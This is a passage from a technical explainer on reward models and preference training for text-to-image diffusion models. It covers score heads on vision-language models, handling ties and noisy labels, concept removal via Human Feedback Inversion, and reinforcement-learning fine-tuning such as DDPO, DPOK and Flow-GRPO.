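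Newer reward models start from a vision-language model, which is a language model that can also read images. The developers keep its understanding of text and pictures but add a scoring head, a few new layers that turn its internal vector into a single number. Ma and colleagues used Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters for HPSv3 and trained all of it. They also trained other versions on the same data, with these accuracies in per cent:

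| Starting model and loss | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B, with uncertainty | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, plain pairwise loss | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, with uncertainty | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The larger vision-language model scores almost 13 points higher than CLIP on HPSv3's own test, even with the plain loss. But the smaller one scores lower than CLIP on the three older tests, so switching to a vision-language model does not explain the gain by itself, and model size seems to matter at least as much.

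Ban and colleagues went further and used Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. They presented the prompt as a user's message and the image as the reply, followed by a special marker. A single linear layer converted the model's internal vector at that marker into the score. During training, they slightly changed each image's brightness, contrast and colour and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on these low-level properties. They trained for one pass over the Arena votes.

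It is unclear how much this larger model improves on PickScore as a training signal. Ban and colleagues tuned the generator FLUX.2 on each preference score alone and had other AI models compare the resulting images with those from the untuned version. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the tuned images in 50.7% of cases with the Arena score and 46.1% with PickScore, while GPT-5.4 picked them in 41.7% with the Arena score and 51.7% with PickScore.

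Training on preferences can also damage the abilities that make vision-language models attractive. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, without preference training, whether each picture was a good image of a caption, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. On Winoground, a test where two captions describe the same things in different arrangements, it chose the right caption 83.4% of the time, against 66.9% for HPSv3. Counting results were mixed, falling from 70.5% to 62.7% on one test and rising slightly on another.

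That comparison calls for caution for two reasons. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL, while Ma and colleagues say it started from the older Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may have existed before preference training. The tests also compare scores for two different prompts, and ordinary preference data doesn't determine how such scores should compare. However, Su and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a smaller Qwen model themselves, and training fewer of its weights helped only a little.

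They also tried keeping the "Yes" probability as the score and training it with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model kept most of its visual reasoning but predicted preferences about 2 percentage points less accurately than one with a scoring head. This may be because a scoring head's outputs have no upper or lower limit, while two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference limits the predicted chance of a win to about 0.73 and keeps the loss above 0.31 even when the prediction is correct.

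### Ties, noisy labels and uncertainty

The Bradley–Terry formula does not cover ties, where a rater likes both images equally. Xu and colleagues leave tied pairs out, which is simple but discards the information that the two images are equally good. Kirstain and colleagues instead set the target to one half for each image. Their loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the target, and for a clear choice it equals the loss above. For a tie, the loss is zero when the scores are equal and 0.12 when they differ by 1, so training moves the two scores closer together. PickScore predicts a tie when the two probabilities differ by less than a threshold, which the researchers set using a separate set of comparisons.

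One can also make the tie a third outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which adds a threshold $\eta$ that the winner has to overcome:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) - \eta\big)$$

Swapping the two scores gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With $\eta = \ln 5$, two images with equal scores tie 67% of the time. If their scores differ by 1, the better one wins 35% of the time, the worse one wins 7%, and they tie 58%. When $\eta$ is zero, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

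In *Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of video generation, a model trained with the plain loss often gave tied videos clearly different scores. With a loss that included ties, the score differences moved close to zero for tied pairs and stayed large for pairs with a clear preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) likewise finds that ignoring ties biases the estimated strength of people's preferences. Neither result shows that including ties makes the model pick the winner more often when there is one.

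Wu, Jiang and colleagues handle some ties differently. If one edited image follows the instruction better and the other looks better, they enter the pair twice, once with each image as the winner. They report steadier training and argue that the double entry teaches the network about trade-offs. But their network averages its two outputs before the loss is computed, so the opposite labels pull the images' averages together, which is mathematically the same as counting the half-and-half target twice.

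Wrong answers are harder to deal with than ties because nothing marks them as wrong. If the scores differ by 4 in favour of one image and the rater clicks the other by mistake, the loss is 4.02, and a few such errors can outweigh many correct answers. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used PickScore to look for doubtful comparisons in a larger version of Pick-a-Pic. Most pairs had nearly equal scores, and the images in these pairs often differed mainly in style, so another person might well have chosen differently. The researchers preferred pairs with large gaps when training an image generator. This filter depends on PickScore being right, because a small gap can also mean that PickScore failed to detect a difference that was obvious to people.

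Ma and colleagues filtered by agreement between annotators, but they also changed the model so that it could express doubt. HPSv3 outputs two numbers for each image, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and treats the score as a random draw from a normal distribution with those values. The predicted probability is the average of the Bradley–Terry probability over all possible draws:

$$P(A \succ B) = \iint \sigma(r_A - r_B)\; \mathcal{N}(r_A \mid \mu_A, s_A)\; \mathcal{N}(r_B \mid \mu_B, s_B)\; dr_A\, dr_B$$

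With means of 1.2 and 0.2 and no spread, the probability that a rater chooses the higher-scoring image is 0.73, as before. With a spread of 1 for each image, it falls to 0.675. The loss then falls from 1.31 to 1.12 when a rater chooses the lower-scoring image, and rises from 0.31 to 0.39 when a rater chooses the higher-scoring one. The network can therefore use a larger spread to reduce the loss from images that people judge inconsistently, but its loss is higher whenever its prediction is right.

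The change raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, but by only 0.7 on ImageReward's test, 0.6 on HPSv3's and 0.1 on HPSv2's (last two rows of the table). The gain on HPSv3's test may be small partly because disputed pairs had already been filtered out. The spread also does not distinguish careless answers from real differences in taste.

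## Teaching a model one concept from ranked images

A reward model that only recognises one painter's style can be much smaller than one that predicts people's general preferences. In 2024, Kim and colleagues trained several such models to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from imitating particular artists or producing images of nudity and bleeding. Their method, Human Feedback Inversion, turns 40 rankings per artist into a soft token, then uses the token to remove that artist's style from Stable Diffusion's weights.

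They use a soft token because an artist's name describes a style poorly. When they asked for a Van Gogh painting without naming a subject, about half of the images showed *The Starry Night*. The name also produced many portraits of Van Gogh himself. Training a model to ignore the name therefore targets his subjects and his face along with his brushwork.

### Ranking images or labelling them

The researchers chose Van Gogh, Edward Hopper and Leonid Afremov, a painter known for bright palette-knife scenes. For each artist, they had ChatGPT write 50 prompts, such as a still life reminiscent of the artist, and generated 20 images per prompt. Fifteen people then ranked some of these 1,000 images in sets of five, from most to least like the artist's style. Kim and colleagues report 200 ranked images per artist in one place and 400 in another. Forty rankings of five images cover 200 images and contain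 400 pairs, which may explain the two figures.

Yes-or-no answers about a style can hide agreement between raters. Suppose two people rank five pictures identically by how closely they resemble a Van Gogh. When asked whether each picture is in his style, one person accepts the four with swirling brushwork, while the other accepts only the one that could pass for a real Van Gogh. Their answers differ on three pictures. A ranking leaves out where each person draws the line, and for a style no line is more correct than another.

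The drawback is that a ranking of five weak imitations of a style looks the same as a ranking of five strong ones. A developer also can't tell from a ranking when enough of the style has been removed.

For nudity, the model has to learn which images are acceptable and which are not. Kim and colleagues' guideline has separate labels for exposed body parts, for partly covered bodies in a sexual context, for partly covered bodies in an acceptable setting such as a beach, and for images safe for children. Images with either of the first two labels counted as nudity, and the others did not. Ranking five beach photographs by how much skin they show would be of little use, since all five are acceptable under the guideline.

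The guideline increased agreement between annotators, but Fleiss' kappa reached only 0.50, slightly below the figure for HPSv2's comparisons. A written rule therefore does not remove all the difficult cases. The researchers had no rule for bleeding as clear as the one for nudity, and they asked people to rank the images by how harmful they looked.

### From rankings to a soft token

The researchers trained a small reward model on the ranked pairs and then used it to score all 1,000 images, so the rankings also influenced the choice among images nobody had ranked.

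The next step is to find a token $v$ that makes the image model produce high-scoring images:

$$v^* = \arg\max_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x\mid v)}\,[\,r(x)\,]$$

Here $p_\theta(x \mid v)$ is the probability that the frozen image model generates image $x$ when the prompt contains $v$. Optimising this directly would mean generating and scoring new images after every change to the token. Kim and colleagues instead reuse the images they already have, which the model made from prompts $c$ containing the artist's name:

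$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\,[\,-r(x)\,\log p_\theta(x\mid v)\,]$$

The token is now trained to make the existing images probable, with each image weighted in proportion to its score. The first formula can be solved by a token that produces one very high-scoring picture over and over, while the second favours a token that reproduces the whole range of images, with the high-scoring ones more common.

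The second formula has a weakness when the scores come from rankings, because such scores have no fixed zero. An image that scores 3 counts three times as much as one that scores 1, but adding 5 to both scores would make the weights 8 and 6, which are nearly equal. The researchers trained only on the 50 highest-scoring images. This reduces the problem, because adding a constant to every score does not change which images are in the top 50.

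The rest of the method is ordinary textual inversion. Training uses the denoising loss in place of the probability term and starts the vector at the embedding of the word "artist". Learning several vectors per concept reproduced the images better but made concept removal worse, especially by lowering the quality of unrelated images.

### Removing the concept from the weights

So far the model has not changed. To remove the concept, Kim and colleagues train it to respond to the token as if the prompt were empty. They make two copies of the model, a student with weights $\theta$ and a teacher with weights $\theta^\star$, and minimise

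$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_{\theta^\star}(x_t\mid v^*),\,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t; v^*) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The first term is the student's noise estimate with the token, and the second is its estimate with no prompt. The stop-gradient operation, sg, treats the second estimate as a fixed target, so training moves the prompted estimate towards the unprompted one. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference between the two estimates, so it has no effect once they are equal.

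The half-finished images $x_t$ come from the teacher, which generates them from the token. After each step the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

$$\theta^\star \leftarrow m\,\theta^\star + (1-m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ between 0 and 1. The teacher's images therefore contain whatever part of the style is still left, and training keeps working on that part. After 1,500 steps the teacher becomes the finished model. Kim and colleagues call this procedure Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, or SDD. It changes only the cross-attention layers and concentrates on the middle denoising steps, where the prompt usually affects the noise estimate most.

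However, users will type the artist's name rather than the token, so the method works only if the changes to the cross-attention layers carry over from the token to the name.

### Results with and without the token

To test this, the researchers asked for paintings of 50 objects "in the style of" each artist, 1,000 images in all. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, to assign each image to one of ten artists. They also gave the token to six existing removal methods, which normally take the artist's name. The table gives the percentage of images that OpenCLIP still assigned to the target artist, first after removal using the name and then after removal using the token.

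| Removal method | What it changes | Van Gogh | Afremov | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 95.9 | 99.9 | 97.6 |
| Negative prompt | Guidance during generation | 15.0 → 17.2 | 92.8 → 0.0 | 36.5 → 16.5 |
| SLD | Guidance during generation | 29.1 → 24.6 | 27.8 → 9.7 | 21.3 → 18.1 |
| SEGA | Guidance during generation | 40.3 → 17.5 | 64.4 → 20.7 | 37.7 → 32.0 |
| FMN | Attention to the target word | 66.6 → 58.6 | 10.7 → 6.5 | 77.1 → 73.2 |
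| UCE | Cross-attention weights, by a direct formula | 66.4 → 77.3 | 44.7 → 92.5 | 51.5 → 72.5 |
| ESD | Cross-attention weights, by fine-tuning | 45.0 → 22.5 | 13.5 → 19.0 | 64.4 → 14.3 |
| SDD | Cross-attention weights, by fine-tuning | 20.6 → 9.5 | 9.9 → 8.8 | 40.4 → 19.8 |

The token lowered the percentage in 16 of 21 cases. When the researchers used SDD to remove Van Gogh by name, 25.5% of the images looked like photographs, as though the model had unlearned painting in general. Using the token instead reduced this to 5.1%. With ESD, however, the token increased the share of photographs for Afremov from 25.4% to 57.2%.

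UCE did worse with the token for all three artists. It solves directly for new cross-attention weights that map the target's embedding to that of the word "art", while preserving 1,733 other artists' names. Such a precise edit probably affects the token without carrying over to the artist's name, which the test prompts contain. FMN also works on one particular token, and it gained little from the change.

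For nudity, the test prompts combined the names of 50 countries with the word "body". NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, classed 74.18% of the original model's 5,000 images as unsafe. SDD reduced this to 2.78% when given the word "nudity" and 0.28% when given the token. With FMN, the token raised the share of unsafe images from 51.5% to 61.3%, and it also worsened FMN's results for bleeding.

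The results are much less favourable when NudeNet is used to detect only exposed body parts. The token lowered the share of unsafe images in eight of the nine configurations tested, but the share with exposed body parts rose in six of them. With SLD, for example, it rose from 9.84% to 15.58%. The raters had also counted sexualised but covered bodies as nudity, so the token may have shifted the focus of some methods away from the most explicit images. SDD improved on both measures, and its share of images with exposed body parts fell from 0.60% to 0.32%.

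### How much the raters contributed

Replacing the name with a token means that the developer describes the concept with pictures and that people have selected those pictures. To separate the effects of these two changes, Kim and colleagues trained a token on the same number of images drawn at random from the model's output. With SDD, 3.2 percentage points more images kept the artist's style with this token than with the one trained on selected images.

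The paper does not specify whether this figure is for Van Gogh or an average over the artists, but the full method improved on the name by about 11 points either way. The human rankings therefore account for less than a third of that improvement, and the rest comes from using generated pictures in place of the name.

For nudity, by contrast, human feedback accounted for most of the improvement. The token trained with human feedback left 2.50 points fewer unsafe images than the word did, and training it without that feedback lost 1.74 of those points. Human labels may have mattered more here because random images from prompts about nudity include many that the rule allows, while nearly every image from a Van Gogh prompt already shows his style.

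A third version used real Van Gogh paintings from the web instead of Stable Diffusion's imitations, and it left 5.1 points more of the style than the full method. The aim is to remove what Stable Diffusion draws when someone types his name, and the model's own images show that more directly.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The researchers told raters who did not know the artist to rank the images by their own aesthetic preference. The interface showed reference images, but the researchers had picked them at random from web pictures with the artist's name in the caption, and some were unrelated, such as photographs of the artist. Raters who relied on taste would rank attractive paintings above clumsy ones, so the token could partly mean "attractive painting". Kim and colleagues do not report how often raters relied on taste. They give agreement figures only for nudity, so readers cannot tell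 how consistent the style rankings were.

People did not judge the finished images either. In the ten-artist test, OpenCLIP assigns every image to one of the ten artists, even if the image shows no trace of any of them. Random assignment would give Van Gogh 10% of the images, so 9.5% is as low as the test can usefully measure. Kim and colleagues observed that most of the images still assigned to him had none of his recognisable features. The test also can't detect fainter traces of his style in images that OpenCLIP assigned to someone else.

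Classifiers can be a reasonable substitute for people in this kind of test. Patel, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *CONCEPTBED*, trained classifiers to recognise 284 concepts and measured how far their confidence dropped on generated images compared with real ones. In a human study, this measure agreed well with people's judgements. Kim and colleagues made no such check for artists' styles, beyond looking at examples.

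Given one image that NudeNet classified as unsafe and one it classified as safe, the reward model trained on human labels for nudity scored the unsafe image higher about 88% of the time. The human labels are most useful where they differ from NudeNet's, but the researchers measured success with NudeNet, which can't detect improvements that only people would notice.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4o to compare the methods' images, and it chose the full method for all three artists. This result adds little evidence, because the request included each method's abbreviated name, so the comparison was not blind, and the chatbot's reasons were inconsistent. It praised the Afremov images for being the most realistic, although the researchers' own measure counts photographic realism as a fault, and it praised the Hopper images for becoming more abstract.

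### Teaching a concept with feedback

The same kind of feedback can steer a model towards something a user wants. *CONCEPTBED* points to a drawback of doing this with a soft token. When prompts contained a token learned by textual inversion, Stable Diffusion's images passed 68.4% of automatic checks on counting, compared with 81.1% for ordinary prompts. The token can dominate the image at the expense of the other words in the prompt. Removing a concept avoids this particular problem because prompts don't need the token afterwards.

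von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues (2023), in *FABRIC*, do without any training. A user marks some images as liked and others as disliked, and these influence the next batch directly. At each denoising step, the software adds noise to a marked image until it is as noisy as the picture in progress, and passes it through the denoising network. It stores what the self-attention layers compute from it. These are the layers that let each region of an image draw on the other regions. With the stored values added, the new picture can draw on the marked image as if it were part of the same canvas.

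Liked images go into the estimate made with the prompt and disliked images into the estimate made without it, so classifier-free guidance pushes the picture towards the liked images and away from the disliked ones. Adding the images worked best during the first half of denoising. The extra pass through the network roughly doubles the generation time, and the model retains none of the feedback once the user has finished.

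Von Rütte and colleagues simulated the users. In one experiment, they used a reward model called the Human Preference Score to pick the best and worst of four images in each of three rounds, for 1,000 prompts. By the third round, the generator had two liked and two disliked images to work from. From the second round on, its images scored higher on PickScore, another reward model, than images from the same generator without feedback. But both reward models are versions of CLIP trained on people's choices between images, so the result mainly shows that images that score well on one also score well on the other.

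The second experiment comes closer to teaching a specific idea. The simulated user had a target picture and always liked the image most similar to it. The generated images moved closer to the target, and negative feedback helped further. But the images within each batch also became far more alike, which is a problem because the method depends on the user's choices, and four similar pictures offer little to choose between.

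Both experiments assume that the model can already produce something close to the desired image. A wine glass filled to the brim is harder to generate, because photographs on the web rarely show one. *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses* (Pyatko, 2025) describes how Rapidata, a company that sells human annotation, tried to teach Stable Diffusion this concept with its own raters. The model generated 12,800 pairs of images over 100 rounds of training, and two people compared each pair. Training adjusted the model's weights directly from these choices, without a reward model. In a parallel run, OpenAI's GPT-4o made the comparisons.

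Pyatko found that asking judges only to choose the image closer to the prompt was not enough. The model collapsed in both runs, whether people or GPT-4o did the judging. The version that worked used an ordered list of requirements. The image should show exactly one glass, seen from the side, with a proper stem and the whole bowl visible. Only then did it matter whether the glass was full and the liquid was wine. An image that met a higher requirement beat one that failed it, regardless of the lower ones. This method combines comparison with a written rule, and it suits a concept that people can define but the model rarely gets completely right.

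GPT-4o had the same list and the same seven worked examples as the raters, but it often failed to detect when the edge of the picture cut off the bowl. The model trained on its choices gradually began to draw glasses that were cut off by the frame. Rapidata's raters compared images from the two runs and increasingly preferred those from the model trained on human feedback. Towards the end, that model's score was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

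The company had an interest in this result, and its own raters both provided the training feedback and judged the final images. The raters said which images they preferred and which had more glitches, so the experiment did not measure how many glasses were full. The comparison is also dated, because OpenAI's reasoning models of the time, o3 and o4-mini-high, already correctly answered the question about the bowl that GPT-4o got wrong.

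### Removal without raters in 2026

In more recent work on removal, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) share Kim and colleagues' complaint about names but address it with software. Their paper, *A Concept is More Than a Word*, describes placing the name in many different contexts. To remove Barack Obama, for example, they train the model to treat a prompt for Obama waving like one for "a man" waving. For celebrities, this improved removal by roughly 50% compared with using the name alone, on a score assigned by a GPT model. The prompts for the concept still contain its name, so the method offers little help with a concept that has no good name.

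Other researchers generated both images in each preference pair automatically. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start with an unwanted image, add noise to about the halfway point, and denoise it again with a harmless prompt. The new image keeps the layout but loses the nudity or the celebrity's face. They then train the model to favour the new image over the original. No person ranks the two images, and the new one counts as preferred only because it came from the harmless prompt. On SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, detections of exposed body parts on prompts designed to provoke them fell from 876 to 6.

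This does not work for objects. A clothed person is an obvious replacement for a naked one, but nothing in particular should replace a golf ball. Patel and colleagues consider preference ill-defined in such cases, so they drop the preferred image and train the model only to move away from the unwanted one. Kim and colleagues had described the same difficulty with colour. A green apple can replace a red one, but red on its own has no clear substitute, so they used the unprompted estimate as their target. People could choose among possible replacements, though none of these teams asked them to.

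A third approach rewards the generator when a detector no longer finds the concept. Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, argue that unsafe concepts are hard to define for ordinary supervised training. They use a nudity classifier's score as one reward and add a second for keeping the harmless content. For the second reward, they caption the generated image with another network, delete the sexual words, and use CLIP to measure how well the image matches the remaining text. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) applies a similar combination to the newer generator FLUX.1 Schnell. Hostile prompts still produced nudity in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 33.4% for the next-best method.

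Nudity detectors exist because people agreed on a definition of nudity and labelled many images with it. *FlowErase-RL* has no such detector for a painter's style and rewards only the CLIP match between the image and the prompt with the artist's name removed. This again defines the style as whatever the name adds to a prompt, which is the definition Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid. On this task, *FlowErase-RL* matched the older ESD, with the artist still recognised in 4% of images.

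Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, trained a classifier on 20 kinds of object and rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.5 for images in which the classifier did not find the object to be removed. A separate classifier then failed to recognise the removed object in 95.4% of images. It still recognised the other objects in 81.6%, compared with 96.4% for SalUn, a method that removed objects less thoroughly. The same approach eliminated nudity on a set of test prompts, but 9.7% of the prompts produced it again after an attacker's software reworded them. Vysotskyi and colleagues warn that a generator may learn to make images in which the detector misses a concept that people can still see, and suggest combining several detectors or adding human evaluation.

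## Training the image model against a reward model

A reward model scores each image, and developers need a way to use the scores to change the generator's weights. They can use the score to set how much each image counts in ordinary training. They can also treat denoising as a series of decisions and reinforce the ones that led to high scores. Most reward models are themselves neural networks, so a third method is to compute directly how each of the generator's weights affects the score and adjust the weights to raise it.

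### Weighting each image by its score

Lee and colleagues used scores as weights. Their method starts from images that the generator has already made, together with the prompts and the reward model's scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises the usual denoising loss, with each image's error multiplied by its score $r$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\big] + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

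The second term is the ordinary loss on captioned web images. It helps the generator keep producing natural-looking pictures, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Suppose one in ten of the generator's pictures for "twenty pitchers" shows exactly twenty, and the reward model gives those pictures 0.9 and the others 0.1. Ignoring the web images, the loss is lowest when each picture's new frequency is proportional to its old frequency times its score. That gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the correct pictures and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the wrong ones, so the tuned model would draw exactly twenty pitchers half the time. If the generator had never drawn twenty, the weighting could not teach it to. Training also still pushes the generator towards the wrong pictures, though each one counts for less than a correct one.

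This calculation treats the denoising loss as an exact log probability rather than a simplified bound, so the method only roughly maximises the expected score.

Lee and colleagues used a reward model to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about 2,700 prompts that specified colours, counts and backgrounds. They trained the image model on 23,000 images that people had labelled, 16,000 that only the reward model had scored, and 625,000 web images. Nine raters then compared the tuned and original models on 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the tuned model's images matched the prompt better. For image quality, at least seven preferred the original in 15% of comparisons and the tuned model in 10%. Some of the tuned model's images were oversaturated or contained duplicated objects.

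The extra data limited this damage. Training only on the labelled images raised FID, which measures statistical distance from real images, from 13.97 to 26.59. Adding the other generated images lowered it to 21.02, and adding the web images lowered it to 16.76. The average score on the test prompts rose from 0.43 to 0.79 with or without the web images.

However, filtering images with the reward model worked almost as well as training on it. The researchers had the original model make 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest scores. At least seven raters preferred the tuned model's images for matching the prompt in 20% of cases, and the filtered images in 10%. For quality, at least seven preferred the filtered images in 20% of cases and the tuned model's in 3%. But filtering leaves the generator unchanged, so it has to make 16 images every time a user wants four.

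### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains the model on new images it generates itself, instead of the fixed set of images. Black, Janner and colleagues developed one such method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed a very similar method in *DPOK*. Both treat each denoising step as an action and the finished image's score as the reward.

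The aim is to increase the expected score $J(\theta)$. The probability of a complete denoising run is the probability of its starting noise multiplied by the probabilities of all its steps:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it does not depend on the weights. This leaves the policy gradient:

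$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

The formula contains the score but not its derivative, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number. Black and colleagues, for example, used the size of the image file as a reward.

The probability of the finished image is too hard to compute, but the probability of one step is easy. In samplers that add fresh noise, the next image is a mean $\mu_\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$:

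$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the random noise at one step pushed the image towards a clearer outline, and the finished picture scored well. Increasing that step's log probability moves the mean towards the image the sampler produced, so the generator becomes more likely to draw the clearer outline next time. A negative reward moves the mean the other way. Most random pushes are unrelated to the final score, so training has to average over many images before the useful pushes stand out.

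Black and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting the average score for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it means that below-average images discourage the steps that produced them. The researchers generated 256 images per round and made four updates from them. After the first update, the images came from a slightly outdated model, so they corrected each step by a ratio:

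$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The correction becomes unreliable if the two models differ too much. Training therefore clips the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each step, which removes the incentive to push the ratio further once it leaves a narrow range around 1. In DDPO, this range extended only 0.0001 on either side.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and up to 398 prompts, DDPO achieved higher scores than repeated rounds of reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward depended on how closely the description matched the prompt. The original model never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had nothing to reinforce. Results for the prompt improved because the model also trained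 on easier combinations of animals and activities. But Black and colleagues measured these gains with automatic scores and did not ask people which images they preferred.

Fan and colleagues had people judge the images. They used reinforcement learning to tune separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park", with ImageReward as the reward model. For comparison, they trained other models with the weighted loss, using the same number of images, 20,000. Eight raters preferred the reinforcement-learning models on average, both for matching the prompt and for image quality. However, the test covered only the four training prompts and did not compare the tuned models with the original.

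With 104 prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55, and with a different set of 183 prompts it rose from 0.13 to 0.58. A separate aesthetic score barely changed. The original model often produced pictures of whiskey for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. ImageReward gave these pictures low scores, and after training the model drew flowers.

### The KL penalty

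A reward model measures only some of what makes a generator useful. Fan and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the frozen copy from before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give to the new model's images:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\,r(x,c)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

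If a model could represent any distribution, the best solution would be

$$p^*(x\mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

If the reference model draws two images equally often and their scores differ by 1, training with $\beta=1$ makes the higher-scoring image 2.7 times as common as the other. With $\beta=0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as common, so the other practically disappears. Variety therefore shrinks as $\beta$ falls, and at small values the reward model's scores almost entirely determine which images appear.

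Nobody can compute this divergence for finished images, because many different denoising runs can end in the same picture. Fan and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and they penalise that sum instead. When both models add the same amount of noise, the penalty for one step is simple:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

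Training compares the predictions of the model being trained and the reference model for the same half-finished image, and penalizes the difference. When Fan and colleagues removed this penalty while training on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", some rabbits had garish colours and unnatural shapes. The penalty preserves what the reference model does well but the reward model fails to measure. It also preserves the reference model's faults, because it applies to useful and harmful changes alike.

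Researchers disagree about how necessary the KL penalty is, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its original version. Black and colleagues left it out, citing evidence from other work that it might do no more than stopping training early. They chose the last saved model before the images visibly deteriorated. On Fan and colleagues' four prompts, their version reached higher ImageReward scores than DPOK, which uses the penalty.

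Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Flow-GRPO* that the penalty and early stopping were not equivalent. Training on PickScore without the penalty preserved image quality by their measures but made the pictures much less varied. With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same high reward and kept its image quality, though training took longer. A developer who looks only at average quality could easily miss the loss of variety and stop training too late.

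In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained a LoRA, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model, and then multiplied it by a number below 1. This moves the model part of the way back to the original. They found that it limited overfitting better than a KL penalty or early stopping, and developers can adjust the number without retraining.

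### Comparing images within a group

Many newer generators use flow matching, and their usual sampler adds no noise after the start. This causes two problems for reinforcement learning. Each half-finished image has only one possible successor, so the sampler never produces alternatives, and the simple formula for a step's log probability no longer applies.

Liu and colleagues solved both by putting randomness back. Flow models mix image and noise as $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. The network $v_\theta$ predicts the direction $\epsilon-x_0$. A normal step of size $h$ moves the image by $-h\,v_\theta$. Flow-GRPO's step is

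$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\Big] + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;z, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

The last term adds fresh noise $z$. The term with $\hat\epsilon$, the network's estimate of the noise already present, removes a little extra noise to compensate. With small enough steps, the images at every noise level have the same overall distribution as before, although individual runs now differ. Each step is a mean plus Gaussian noise, as in DDPO.

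The other half of the method comes from group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers developed for language models. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and training compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the image's advantage. Suppose the generator makes four images for "twenty cream pitchers", with scores of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. The mean is 0.4, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.64+0.04+0.04+0.64)/4}=0.58$.

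| Picture | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.37 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.34 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.37 |

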